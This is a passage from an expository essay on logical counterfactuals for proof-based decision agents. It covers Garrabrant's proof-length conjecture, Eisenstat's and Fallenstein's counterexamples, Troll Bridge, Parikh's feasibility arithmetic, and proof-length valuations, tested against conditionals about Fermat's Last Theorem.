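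The bibliography in Anthropic's account of the Lean proof allows a crude comparison of lengths. Ribet's paper has 46 pages, and the two papers by Wiles and Taylor have 129. The opposing proof therefore has 175 pages, almost four times as many as Ribet's, and case 1 passes. However, the argument also needs a theorem by Barry Mazur, which shows that Frey's curve meets a condition of Ribet's theorem. Mazur's paper has 154 pages. Including it makes r 200 and r + w 329, and the criterion then gives no verdict. But Wiles's argument also rests on long earlier works, among them a book by Robert Langlands, and adding those could make case 1 pass again. Page counts can't show whether case 1 passes, and the Lean files cover only the special cases that the proof needs.

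A new ten-page proof of the modularity theorem would reverse the verdict. "If Fermat's theorem is false, every elliptic curve is modular" would then have a ten-page proof, while the proof that some curve is not modular would still take 46 pages or more, unless the new ideas shortened that too. By the criterion, if Fermat's theorem were false, all curves would still be modular and Ribet's theorem would fail instead. But the usual reason for accepting case 1 is that Ribet's argument leads from the supposition to the non-modular curve, and a shorter, unrelated proof of modularity would leave that argument as good as before.

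The new proof would not change the facts about length either, because ℓ measures the shortest proof that exists, whether or not anyone has found it. If a ten-page proof of modularity exists, case 1 fails the test now and failed it in the 1980s, when number theorists had good reason to argue as they did. The shortest proof of Fermat's theorem might also avoid Ribet's theorem, as the modern proof in Buzzard's project does. If such a proof were shorter than the argument through Frey's curve, both conditionals in case 1 would take about F to prove, and there would be no verdict.

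The criterion gives no verdict on case 6 if the shortest proof of the classification is longer than F, because explosion then yields the classification and its negation in proofs of the same length. The printed page counts suggest that it is longer. Buzzard's figure of 2,000 to 3,000 pages makes this less clear, though even a proof a little over half as long as F would be too long for a verdict. The criterion doesn't give the wrong answer, however. It would imply that the classification would fail only if there were a derivation of that failure much shorter than F, and such a derivation would show that the two theorems were related after all.

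### Accepting too little and too much

The criterion distinguishes poorly between consequences when the antecedent has a short refutation. A commenter on the conjecture argued that its converse looks plainly false, using the false equation 52×63=3126 (the correct product is 3276). This equation does not seem to imply that some map needs five colours to give neighbouring regions different colours, which would contradict the four-colour theorem. It seems much more to imply that 51×63=3063, which follows by subtracting 63 from both sides.

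The false product yields both the five-colour map and the four-colour theorem by explosion, each in a few lines. Garrabrant's criterion therefore does not accept the map, but it also does not accept that the theorem would still hold, although nobody thinks that one wrong multiplication would affect it. The criterion may not even accept 51×63=3063, since deriving this by subtraction is hardly shorter than deriving its negation by explosion. An acceptable consequence need not have a much shorter proof than its negation, so the criterion cannot serve as a definition.

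The antecedent 0=1 has the same problem. Proving "If 0 were 1, 2+2 would be 5" takes one addition, but PA's refutation of 0=1 is almost as short. The criterion handles P=NP better. The argument that a fast method for NP problems would find encryption keys is short, and proving the opposing conditional would require something close to a proof of P≠NP. If every proof of P≠NP is long, the verdict would stay the same after someone found one, as Soares and Fallenstein thought it should.

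The criterion is therefore most useful to an agent whose own action is hard to predict. For the earlier one-line program that always plays Low, "if it plays Med, the outcome is 2" and "if it plays Med, the outcome is 3" both have short proofs. Neither statement meets Garrabrant's criterion, so the criterion avoids the mistake of provable implication but doesn't give the right payoff. If the program ran for a trillion steps before playing Low, and predicting its move required following them all, computing the payoff for Med would be much quicker, and the first statement would meet the criterion.

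A long refutation creates the opposite difficulty, because the accepted consequences can contradict one another, as the Lean proof illustrates. The platform on which Anthropic's model worked checked each of the 29,511 theorems separately, taking for granted the theorems on which it directly relies. Each check establishes a link of the form "if these theorems hold, then so does this one", with a proof that averages about 440 lines. If F is anywhere near the millions of lines of the known proof, each link's proof is far shorter than a third of F, so the criterion accepts that the link would still hold if Fermat's theorem were false. But the links together prove Fermat's theorem, so combining them with the supposition that it is false leads to a contradiction in relatively few steps.

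Similarly, an author can reasonably believe every sentence in a book and also believe that the book contains a mistake, even though these beliefs are inconsistent together. An agent that asks only for the payoff of each action may never combine enough accepted consequences for the inconsistency to matter. But someone who wants to describe how mathematics would be if Fermat's theorem were false cannot avoid it, because at least one link would have to fail and the criterion accepts them all.

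### Changing the axioms

Two sets of axioms can prove the same theorems with proofs of very different lengths. If PA proves the modularity theorem, adding that theorem as an axiom lets PA prove nothing new but gives the theorem a one-line proof. This makes "If Fermat's theorem is false, every elliptic curve is modular" trivial and reverses the verdict on case 1. Adding Fermat's theorem itself gives A a one-line refutation, and almost all the verdicts in the table disappear.

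A participant in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* thought this could be useful. If the theorems an agent already knows add nothing to proof length, different agents will find different dependencies natural. But then someone has to choose which theorems to leave out of the count. The usual verdict on case 1 requires counting the full length of modularity's proof, and the only reason to count it is that one expects modularity to fail. Brogaard and Salerno's account of closeness between impossible worlds had the same weakness, since the choice of background facts determined the answer.

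The criterion also depends on how proof length is measured. Buss, in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, describes a way to give every theorem of arithmetic a proof with the same small number of lines. The method assigns a code number k to each proof and takes the sentence "S, and k=k" as an axiom, where S is the theorem proved. A computer can still recognise the axioms by decoding k, and S follows immediately from its axiom. If length means number of lines, the criterion then cannot distinguish A → B from A → ¬B whenever PA refutes A, because both have equally short proofs. Counting symbols avoids this problem, since each axiom writes the enormous number k in full.

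Adding stronger axioms can shorten proofs however length is counted. Kurt Gödel's speed-up theorem, announced in 1936, states that for any computable function, stronger systems shorten some proofs by more than that function. A sentence G shows how this can happen if it asserts "G has no proof in PA of fewer than N symbols", where N is an enormous number with a short name.

1. Suppose G had such a proof. PA could check it and prove that it exists, which contradicts G. PA would then prove both G and not-G.
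2. So if PA is consistent, G is true. This argument is short, and PA can carry it out.
3. PA together with the axiom "PA is consistent" therefore has a short proof of G.
4. PA alone also proves G, because it can examine the finitely many candidate proofs one by one. But since G is true, any proof of it in PA has at least N symbols.

By step 2, PA has a short proof that if G were false, PA would be inconsistent. The opposing conditional takes nearly N symbols to prove in PA, so with not-G as the antecedent, the criterion accepts "PA would be inconsistent". If we add the consistency axiom, "PA would be consistent" follows in one line, and the criterion accepts that instead. The new axiom is true, as far as anyone knows, but adding it makes the answer worse, because a short proof of G would show PA to be inconsistent.

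Parikh found a related gap, which Buss also reports. For some sentences S, the shortest proof of S in PA is vastly longer than the shortest proof in PA of "PA proves S". The gap can exceed any primitive recursive function, including towers of exponentials. A reasoner allowed to infer S from "PA proves S" can use the shorter proof instead. Because proof length depends on the proof system and Garrabrant didn't specify one, it is unclear which conditionals the conjecture covers.

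A fault in Lean gave an extreme example of how a single axiom can shorten proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. When asked for a part starting at an astronomically large position, the function's logical definition returned an empty text, but its compiled program returned the whole original. Lean can accept the output of compiled programs as proof through an extra axiom. With that axiom, one could prove that the empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction Fermat's theorem followed by explosion in a few lines. Every other sentence followed just as quickly, so shortest proof length could have distinguished very little in that system. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and does not depend on the fault, which Lean's developers have since corrected.

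### Parikh's safe contradictions

Chow saw promise in limiting the length of deductions from an impossible supposition. There is a contradictory theory in which this provably works. The logician Rohit Parikh, in *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* (1971), examined the idea that some numbers are too large for anyone to reach. He started from arithmetic with symbols for all primitive recursive functions and added a predicate F(x), read as "x is feasible". As Buss describes the theory, the new axioms include these, where θ names some extremely large number:

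- F(0).
- If F(x), then F(x+1).
- Not F(θ).

The rule of induction does not apply to sentences that contain F, since otherwise it would prove that every number is feasible. The theory is still inconsistent, because starting from 0 and applying the second axiom θ times proves that θ is feasible, but this proof is extremely long. Parikh showed that if a proof in this theory is short enough relative to θ, and its conclusion does not mention feasibility, then ordinary arithmetic already proves the conclusion. *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* (Carbone 1999) summarises the result as saying that sufficiently short proofs in the theory prove only true statements of arithmetic.

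To see why in a simple case, suppose that a proof applies the second axiom only to particular numbers, and to fewer than θ of them. Then for some number m below θ, the proof never uses the step from m to m+1. If "feasible" is interpreted as "at most m", then 0 is feasible, θ is not, and every step that the proof uses is correct. So if the proof's conclusion is about ordinary arithmetic, it must be true.

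Cleverer proofs can reach large numbers in fewer steps. A number x is "good" if adding x to any feasible number gives a feasible number. The number 1 is good, and if x is good then so is 2x, because one can add x twice. After n doublings, the proof has shown that 2ⁿ is good and therefore feasible. More complicated definitions reach large numbers in even fewer steps, so θ has to be far larger than an exponential function of the proof's length.

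Sazonov (1995) considers the theory not fully adequate as an account of feasibility, but this does not affect its value as an example of reasoning with a contradiction. Explosion remains valid in the theory, and we can tell in advance how long a proof can be before explosion becomes a danger.

Because "feasible" is a new word, one can require every statement without it to remain true. This is impossible when supposing that Fermat's theorem is false, since that supposition is itself a statement of arithmetic and the aim in case 1 is to find further false statements that would follow from it. A weaker guarantee still holds. If a sentence B has a refutation of b symbols, then by the third inequality above, any proof of A → B has at least F − b − c symbols, where F is again the length of the shortest proof of Fermat's theorem. Short deductions from A therefore never contradict anything with a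 short proof, such as 2+2=4, but they may contradict theorems whose proofs are long.

The other difference is that Parikh could make θ as large as he needed and prove that any derivation of a contradiction would be long. For Fermat's theorem, the only evidence that F is large is that centuries of work have produced no short proof. If Fermat's claimed proof was correct and only a little too long for his margin, a few pages of deductions from the supposition could reach 2+2=5.

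## A counterexample to the proof-length conjecture

Comparing proof lengths mostly gives either the right verdict or none on the Fermat conditionals. A clear refutation of Garrabrant's conjecture needs sentences A and B such that A → B has a much shorter proof than A → ¬B, but B plainly would not be true if A were. Sam Eisenstat described such a pair in a comment on the conjecture and then simplified it in a post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*.

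### The agent and its universe

The example consists of two programs. One chooses an action, and the other, which Eisenstat calls the universe, computes the payoff.

- **The universe.** If the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. If the agent takes any other action, the payoff is 5.
- **The agent.** It searches for a proof in PA of "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 10". If there is one, it takes action 1. Otherwise it takes action 2.

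Both programs need a halting oracle like the one Soares and Fallenstein assumed. The agent is a simplified version of theirs that does not search for proofs about action 2, because that action obviously yields 5.

Assuming that PA is consistent, the agent finds no proof, takes action 2 and gets 5. The universe gives 10 for action 1 if PA is consistent, so the natural conclusion is that the agent would have got 10 by taking action 1, but PA proves that it would have got 0.

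### How PA reaches the wrong answer

The following argument uses only steps that PA can carry out.

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1.
2. According to its code, it does this only if its search succeeds. So PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 10".
3. Given such a proof, PA can verify that the agent's search succeeds. So PA also proves "the agent takes action 1".
4. From these two results, PA proves "the payoff is 10". The universe pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
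5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is therefore inconsistent.
6. If PA is inconsistent, the universe pays 0 for action 1.

PA therefore proves "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0". Eisenstat's post instead adds to PA the axiom "the agent takes action 1 and the payoff is not 0", and shows that the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. Gödel's theorem also applies to such extensions of PA, as the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains, so the enlarged theory is inconsistent, which means that PA refutes the added axiom.

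If PA is consistent, it does not prove the opposite conditional, "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is not 0", so the proof length of that conditional is infinite. A consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it has a nonstandard model in which the sentence "PA is inconsistent" is true. In that model the agent's search succeeds, the agent takes action 1 and the payoff is 0, which makes the opposite conditional false.

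Garrabrant's conjecture then implies that getting 0 is a legitimate consequence of taking action 1. It also implies that PA would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1. Eisenstat's objection does not require certainty that the answer is 10. Even if someone divided their probability between 0 and 10, it would still be surprising if the correct theory of counterfactuals were certain of 0.

Explosion does not cause this mistake. PA proves that the agent takes action 1 if and only if PA is inconsistent, so PA cannot refute "the agent takes action 1" if it is consistent. The example therefore also counts against provable implication, in a case where PA cannot refute the antecedent. Testing the best outcome first protects Soares and Fallenstein's agent from explosion, but it does not help here. Eisenstat's original comment used a fuller agent with the "playing chicken" rule, and that agent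 also settles for 5.

### Bounding the search

Eisenstat also gives a second version, in which the agent considers only proofs of up to n symbols. This answers the objection that the first example depends on comparing a finite length with an infinite one. The argument for a payoff of 0 barely changes. The limit n appears in it only as a numeral of about log n digits, so the proof has length O(log n).

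PA now also proves "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 10". Since the search is finite, PA proves that no candidate proof succeeds and that the agent therefore takes action 2. The conditional about action 1 then follows by explosion. But every proof of it has more than n symbols. If there were one with n or fewer symbols, the agent would find it and take action 1, and PA would prove that the payoff is both 0 and 10.

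Raising n from a million to a trillion adds only six digits to the numeral, but it multiplies the lower bound on the opposing proof's length by a million. If a defender demands a bigger gap, one can choose an enormous n with a short name. This version also meets the strict definition of a logical counterfactual, because PA refutes the antecedent.

A better defence is that Eisenstat's example seems to fit Garrabrant's exception for short proofs in stronger theories. If we add "PA is consistent" as an axiom, "action 1 yields 10" follows in a line or two, and the consistency of PA is why people expect 10.

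However, moving to the stronger theory does not make the conjecture give the right answer. The proof that action 1 pays 0 is still available there and is also fairly short, so the conjecture may simply give no verdict. Eisenstat also noted that the example works for theories that extend PA. If we measure length in a stronger theory, we can let the universe depend on the consistency of that theory and let the agent search for proofs in it. A defender can then move to a still stronger theory, but nobody can apply the conjecture without settling on one. (*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* instead adds the consistency of PA to the premises and uses a ratio of proof lengths.)

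### From effect back to cause

Eisenstat locates the fault in step 2, which infers from the agent's action that its search succeeded. The inference is logically valid, but the search's success causes the agent to take action 1. Asking what would happen if the agent took action 1 should not change our view of what came before it.

Causal models already handle this. In a graph of such a model, replacing a variable's equation cuts the links from its causes and keeps the links to its effects. In Eisenstat's example, the relevant facts are:

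- whether PA is consistent;
- whether the search succeeds, which an inconsistency in PA would guarantee;
- the action, which depends on the search;
- the payoff, which depends on the action and on whether PA is consistent.

If we cut the link from the search to the action and set the action to 1, PA remains consistent, so the payoff is 10. PA's proof instead goes backward from the action to the search, then to an inconsistency in PA, and then forward to the payoff.

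*Troll Bridge*, a later post on a version of the same problem, compares this to the Smoking Lesion puzzle, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. Smokers get cancer more often, so someone who treats their own decision to smoke as evidence of cancer will abstain, although abstaining does nothing to prevent it. Evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one would expect after learning that one had taken it, seems to recommend abstaining. According to the post, a proof-based agent makes a similar mistake when it assumes that it takes an action and derives what else must be true.

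In this example, proof length cannot be used to distinguish a counterfactual from its converse. "If PA were inconsistent, the agent would take action 1" sounds right, because an inconsistent PA would make the search succeed. The converse, "If the agent took action 1, PA would be inconsistent", sounds wrong, but PA proves both implications and neither proof is long.

Eisenstat's diagnosis does not yet provide a replacement criterion, since he knows of no good counterpart in logic to cutting links. The graph above is easy to draw because the example specifies two short programs, but in general it is hard to say which mathematical facts cause a program's output. Forbidding every inference from an action to the mathematics behind it would also be a mistake. If two programs with different code play a Prisoner's Dilemma and rely on the same mathematical fact, one program's action may give information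 about the other's only through that fact. A participant in a later discussion thought that some short inferences of this kind were needed to handle logically related algorithms.

### Fallenstein's example

Benja Fallenstein had already found a related problem for proof-based agents. Action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays 0. The agent is Soares and Fallenstein's. It tests the payoffs 10, 5 and 0 in that order, and for each payoff it tests action 1 before action 2.

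Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it does not". PA proves S by the following argument:

1. Suppose PA proves S. By the definition of the payoffs, PA then proves "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0".
2. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. Its search would have stopped at the easy proof that action 2 pays 5, so it must first have found a proof that action 1 pays 10 or 5.
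3. That proof, together with the proof that action 1 pays 0, shows that the agent does not take action 1. So PA proves that it does not.
4. Dropping the second supposition gives S. PA therefore proves "if PA proves S, then S".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

Löb's theorem holds for any formal system that includes PA, as *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) states it.

PA derives from S that action 1 yields 0. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. But PA does not actually prove that the agent avoids action 1, because the agent tests the best outcome first, which prevents such proofs. So the condition for action 1 to yield 0 is not met, and the intuitive answer is again that action 1 would have yielded 10.

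In Fallenstein's explanation, a proof-based agent in effect treats the models of PA as worlds and expects an action to give a certain payoff if it does so in every model where the agent takes that action. In this example, the agent takes action 1 only in models where "PA proves that the agent does not take action 1" is true. These are the models in which action 1 gives a payoff of 0. Testing the best outcome first guarantees that the agent takes action 1 in some models, but these are the wrong models for judging what would happen if it did.

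Fallenstein considers this example worse than one in which PA proves no payoff for either action. Suppose action 1 is better if PA is consistent and action 2 is better if it is not. PA then does not prove either action's payoff. The agent may choose badly, but the missing proofs at least show that it has no basis for a choice. In Fallenstein's example, PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, so the agent gets no such warning.

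A program that takes action 1 without searching for proofs would get 10 in both Fallenstein's problem and Eisenstat's. This does not by itself show what the original agent would have got, because replacing a program is different from asking what would happen if the same program gave another output. Fallenstein illustrates the difference with a problem in which an agent is punished for taking the same action as a certain fixed agent. Another program can avoid the punishment by acting differently, but the fixed agent cannot, because if its output were different, the punished action would be too.

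### Can the agent control whether PA is consistent?

*Troll Bridge* turns Eisenstat's example into a story. An agent chooses whether to cross a bridge, which a troll will blow up if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, −10 if it is blown up, and 0 for staying off the bridge. PA proves that if the agent crosses, it gets −10, so the agent stays off. *Troll Bridge* accepts that an agent which acts only on proofs might reasonably refuse to cross, since it cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up seems wrong.

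One defence of the agent is that it can coherently regard its action as controlling whether PA is consistent. A commenter on the original example suggested that the agent might think, "if I freely chose this action, I would make PA inconsistent and get 0", though the commenter mostly did not accept this view. Someone in the later discussion defended it at more length, arguing that if the agent's source code implies that it will not cross, and it crosses anyway, then PA proves both that it crosses and that it does not. This argument is strongest in the bounded version, where PA does prove that the agent will not take action 1.

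Another commenter replied that the dependence runs the other way, from whether PA is consistent to what the agent does. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should infer that PA is inconsistent, but the agent should not use that inference when deciding whether to cross. *Troll Bridge* agreed, and did not treat it as absurd in itself that an agent could control PA's consistency by doing something that PA rules out. Its objection was that the agent's belief that crossing is bad supports itself. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing is bad because a proof that crossing is bad would make crossing bad.

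The author gave the analogy of a chess player who sees that putting her queen in danger would force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that she should therefore avoid the move. Her mistake is to treat the move as evidence that she would play badly afterwards, before she has worked out whether it is a good move. A commenter replied that a player who is unsure of her skill may sensibly avoid moves that are dangerous for weak players. The author accepted this as a rule of thumb, but not when the player's only reason to think the move would be a mistake is that she has already concluded it would turn out badly.

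A version of the problem with probabilities makes the agent's refusal to cross harder to justify. This agent assigns probability 0 to anything that its logic refutes. It crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, which is another form of the chicken rule, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. A similar argument from Löb's theorem makes the agent certain that crossing leads to an explosion, so it doesn't cross even if it would lose only 0.000001 in an explosion and gain 10 by crossing safely. One would expect it to cross if it thought the risk of an explosion was small.

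### Relative to whose knowledge?

Eisenstat himself raised another defence, which participants had discussed at the workshop. Perhaps a counterfactual is correct only relative to what a reasoner knows. We are confident that PA is consistent whatever the agent does, so relative to our knowledge, action 1 would have yielded 10. Someone who reasons only in PA does not know this and may treat PA's consistency as depending on the action.

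Eisenstat was not satisfied with this defence. Ignorance about whether PA is consistent would explain why a reasoner had no opinion about the payoff of action 1, but not why the reasoner should be certain that it is 0. To be certain, the reasoner has to treat the agent as controlling PA's consistency, although nothing in the set-up suggests such control. When he wrote the comment, he thought a better understanding of the proof might make this look less strange. In his later post, he traced the apparent control to the inference from the action back to the search, which made him more confident that the answer 0 was wrong.

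### The Fermat conditionals again

Eisenstat's example gives no direct reason to change the verdicts on the six Fermat conditionals, because none of them is about a program that searches for proofs about itself. "If Fermat's theorem were false, 2+2 would still be 4" has a short proof because 2+2=4 does. That proof doesn't use the antecedent, so it cannot go wrong by reasoning backwards from it. The short proofs that exclude 2+2=5 and 3³+4³=5³ don't use the antecedent either. But the example does show that a large difference in proof length doesn't guarantee that a conditional is acceptable, so each of these verdicts needs further support, such as the fact that the proof doesn't use the antecedent.

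One could try to save the conjecture by restricting it to sentences that are not about proofs. This would exclude many of the decision problems that motivated it, in which programs reason about one another and about themselves. It is also hard to say which sentences of arithmetic are about proofs. By a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970, "PA is inconsistent" is equivalent to the claim that a certain polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. That claim looks much like the claim that Fermat's equation has one.

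The idea that an agent could make PA inconsistent also has a counterpart for Fermat's theorem. If the theorem had a counterexample, PA could verify it by calculation. Since PA also proves the theorem, by assumption, PA would be inconsistent. For this argument, PA must establish that it proves the theorem, and the obvious way is to check the whole proof. The argument is then about as long as the shortest proof of Fermat's theorem, so the conjecture does not settle the counterfactual. But by Parikh's result, "PA proves S" sometimes has a far shorter proof than S itself. If this were true of Fermat's theorem, the conjecture would imply that PA would be inconsistent if the theorem were false.

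Eisenstat's diagnosis raises a more serious difficulty for case 1, the conditional that if Fermat's theorem were false, some elliptic curve would not be modular. In the known proof, Fermat's theorem holds because the relevant curves are modular, so inferring a non-modular curve from the theorem's failure could be reasoning from effect back to cause. If we drew a graph with a link from modularity to Fermat's theorem and cut that link, all elliptic curves would still be modular, and case 1 would be false. But Frey's curve is constructed from the numbers in the counterexample, which suggests a link in the opposite direction. We cannot apply a ban on backward reasoning here until someone specifies which mathematical facts depend on which, and the axioms of PA do not determine this.

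## Valuations built from proof length

Garrabrant's conjecture gives a verdict only when one proof is much shorter than the other. A valuation, which assigns sentences numbers from 0 to 1 without necessarily obeying all the laws of probability, can turn the same proof lengths into graded answers. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposes a valuation that its author worked out with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a workshop, after Eisenstat had refuted the conjecture.

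### A ratio of two lengths

Let S be a set of axioms and d(B) the length of the shortest proof of B from S, or infinity if there is none. The value of B is

v(B) = d(¬B) / (d(B) + d(¬B)).

To evaluate a counterfactual, one adds its antecedent to the axioms. For the Fermat conditionals, S is PA plus "Fermat's theorem is false". The values of B and not-B add to 1. If S is consistent, every theorem of S gets 1 and every sentence that S refutes gets 0, so the valuation agrees with provable implication. A sentence that S leaves undecided has no value, though one could search proofs of bounded length and take the limit, which is one half. The valuation gives information beyond provability only when S is inconsistent, because every sentence then has a proof and all the lengths are finite.

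Suppose the shortest proof of a contradiction from S is a million symbols long. A contradiction implies every sentence (explosion), so every sentence of ordinary size has a proof from S that is not much longer than that. This length and the others below are invented.

| Consequent | Its proof | Proof of its negation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Some elliptic curve is not modular | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.83 |
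| 2. 2+2=4 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.9999 |
| 3. 2+2=5 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| 4. A rewording of the theorem is false | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.999 |
| 5. 3³+4³=5³ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 6. The classification of finite simple groups holds | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 |

Garrabrant's working test, that one proof is less than half as long as the other, corresponds to a value above 2/3. The valuation therefore accepts and rejects the same conditionals as the conjecture, but it also assigns values to conditionals that the conjecture leaves undecided. For case 1, the page counts of the published papers give 0.79 without Mazur's paper and 0.62 with it. The imaginary ten-page proof of the modularity theorem would reduce 0.79 to 0.18, so the valuation is just as sensitive to unrelated short proofs as the conjecture.

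Case 6, where the conjecture gave no verdict, gets one half because explosion gives equally short proofs of the classification and its negation. Few people would think that a counterexample to Fermat's theorem would make the classification as likely to be false as true. Even if the classification had a proof of 500,000 symbols, half the length of the contradiction's proof, its value would be at most 2/3.

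With the antecedent 0=1, nearly every sentence gets a value near one half. If the shortest contradiction has length N, every value lies between 1/(N+2) and (N+1)/(N+2), according to the post. For N = 1,000,000 this range excludes almost nothing. For N = 20 it is 1/22 to 21/22, and reaching either end would take a proof one symbol long. If 2+2=5 takes 15 symbols to derive from 0=1 and its negation takes 21, then 2+2=5 has a value of 0.58. Longer sentences get closer to one half, since any proof of a sentence or its negation must contain the sentence. A sentence of 1,000 symbols might take between 1,000 and 1,020 symbols to prove or disprove, which keeps its value within about 0.005 of one half.

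The post suggests that this may be desirable. A mathematician could reason fairly confidently about how mathematics would look if Fermat's theorem were false, but it is hard to say much about mathematics in which 1+1=3. This is right for most consequents but less convincing for "if 0 were 1, 2+2 would be 5", which should get a value above 0.58.

### Where the values stop adding up

If the values were probabilities, the values of "B and C" and "B and not-C" would sum to the value of B. The post shows that this holds approximately when B, C or one of their negations has a proof of length n, where n is much smaller than N, the length of the shortest contradiction. The error is of order n/N. For example, if B is 2+2=4 and C is the classification, "B and C" and "B and not-C" each get about one half, which sum to approximately the value of B, close to 1.

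The rule can fail when all the proofs are long. Suppose B has a proof of length N/2 and C has one of length N/3, and these proofs share nothing with each other or with the contradiction.

- B gets 2/3, since proving its negation takes about N.
- "B and C" takes N/2 + N/3 = 5N/6 to prove, and its negation takes about N, so it gets 6/11.
- "B and not-C" takes about N to prove, and its negation follows from C alone, in N/3, so it gets 1/4.

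The last two values add up to about 0.80, well above 2/3. The post's author did not know whether someone could use this to break the proposal. A commenter added that the rule holds when C has a short proof from B but not when B has a short proof from C.

A remote digit of pi is a more extreme example. If every proof of the digit's value is longer than N, the shortest proof that the digit is 0 uses explosion, and so does the shortest proof that it is not 0. The same is true of the other nine digits, so each of the ten possibilities gets a value of one half. These values add up to 5 rather than 1, so one half cannot mean even odds, in case 6 or anywhere else.

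An agent that compares actions does not need full probabilities, but it must avoid being nearly certain of two different payoffs for the same action. Provable implication failed to prevent this, but another comment on the post shows that the ratio does. Suppose there is a short proof that the payoffs u and u′ differ. A proof that the action yields u and a proof that it yields u′ together give a contradiction, so one of them has length at least about N/2. The payoff with the longer proof then has a value of at most about 2/3. The limit is in fact lower, because a proof that the action yields u′ is, with a short addition, also a proof that it does not yield u. The value of each payoff is therefore at most about the length of the other's proof divided by the sum of both lengths, and the two values cannot add up to much more than 1.

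### The agent example with an extra premise

In Eisenstat's first counterexample, PA proved that action 1 would yield 0, although the universe's code makes it yield 10 if PA is consistent. The ratio alone does not correct this, because PA plus "the agent takes action 1" is a consistent set of premises, so the ratio assigns the value 1 to a payoff of 0.

The post fixes this by adding "PA is consistent" to the premises. The premises are then inconsistent, because the agent takes action 2 if PA is consistent, and proof lengths now matter. A payoff of 10 follows in a few lines from the universe's code and the premises. Deriving a payoff of 0 requires proving Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, using it to show that the agent takes action 2, and deriving the payoff from the contradiction with the premises. If the first proof takes 200 symbols and the second takes 20,000, the payoff of 10 gets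 a valuation of 0.99. The post's author conceded that there might be a much shorter proof of the wrong payoff, but thought that the example was sound and that the same fix worked for Fallenstein's example.

A commenter pointed out that adding proved theorems to the axioms can undermine this answer. The contradiction is much easier to find for someone who already has the incompleteness theorem as an axiom. If this shortened the second proof from 20,000 symbols to 400, the value of the payoff of 10 would fall from 0.99 to 0.67, even though the agent and the universe would be the same.

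The general proposal uses a sequence of theories in which PA+1 is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. The post conjectures that, for theories far enough along the sequence, the correct payoff for an action is the one with a high value. It restricts the conjecture to agents and universes defined entirely by what these theories prove, because theories far enough along eventually settle what such programs do. The conjecture also applies only when someone outside the agent uses the valuation to judge it. The post makes no claims about an agent that uses the valuation to choose its own actions, which would not be defined entirely by what these theories prove.

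A commenter asked about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the box contains a million only if the predictor can prove, within a fixed number of steps, that the agent will take one box. Another participant guessed that "the box contains a million" and "the box is empty" would each get a value of about one half, but was not sure.

### Eisenstat's second counterexample

Eisenstat soon found a counterexample to a version of the new conjecture that uses the soundness of PA instead of its consistency. The post now includes a note that the revived conjecture fails too. The counterexample requires an arithmetical statement X with no proof or refutation shorter than L symbols, such as "this digit of pi is even" for a sufficiently remote digit.

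- **The universe.** If the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false. Any other action pays 5.
- **The agent.** As in the bounded version of the first counterexample, it takes action 1 if PA proves in fewer than L symbols that doing so pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

The agent finds no such proof, because a short extension of one in PA would prove X. It takes action 2 and gets 5. If the digit is odd, action 1 would have given 0.

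The premises are now PA, the soundness of PA (an axiom "if PA proves B, then B" for each sentence B), and "the agent takes action 1".

1. The agent takes action 1, so its search succeeded, and PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 10".
2. PA is sound, so that conditional is true.
3. The agent takes action 1, so the payoff is 10.

This proof takes a few lines, whether the digit is even or odd. A short proof that the payoff is 0 would amount to a short proof that the digit is odd. The premises are inconsistent, so such a proof exists, but Eisenstat argued that if X is unrelated to the decision problem, the proof should still be about as long as L. The payoff of 10 therefore gets a value near 1 even when the correct answer is 0. By the same reasoning, supposing that the agent takes action 1 gives "the digit of pi is even" a value near 1, even if the digit is odd.

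For a digit of pi, the consistency of PA is enough. If the agent takes action 1, PA can check that its search succeeded, so PA proves that the payoff is 10 and hence that the digit is even. If the digit were odd, PA could also prove that by computing it, and PA would be inconsistent. Using a higher theory does not help, because it includes the same short argument. One could still save the conjecture's exact wording by objecting that neither a search with a length limit nor a digit of pi belongs to the restricted class of programs, but that class excludes most programs an agent might meet. Eisenstat thought the example relied on nothing deep, since it is easy to produce statements that are hard to evaluate.

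One commenter at first accepted the payoff of 10, then recognised the same backward inference from action to mathematics that had undermined Garrabrant's conjecture. One could avoid this inference by replacing the agent's code with the action everywhere the code occurs in the universe's program before running it. But this would miss logically related programs with different code, so the commenter kept the valuation as the best available candidate for an objective theory.

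### Contradictions that nobody has noticed

The post's author raised another objection, based on naive set theory. In the late nineteenth century, mathematicians assumed that for every condition there is a set of all the things that satisfy it. Bertrand Russell then considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set is a member of itself if and only if it is not. The contradiction takes only a few lines to derive, yet mathematicians had been reasoning mostly coherently from this assumption because they had not noticed it.

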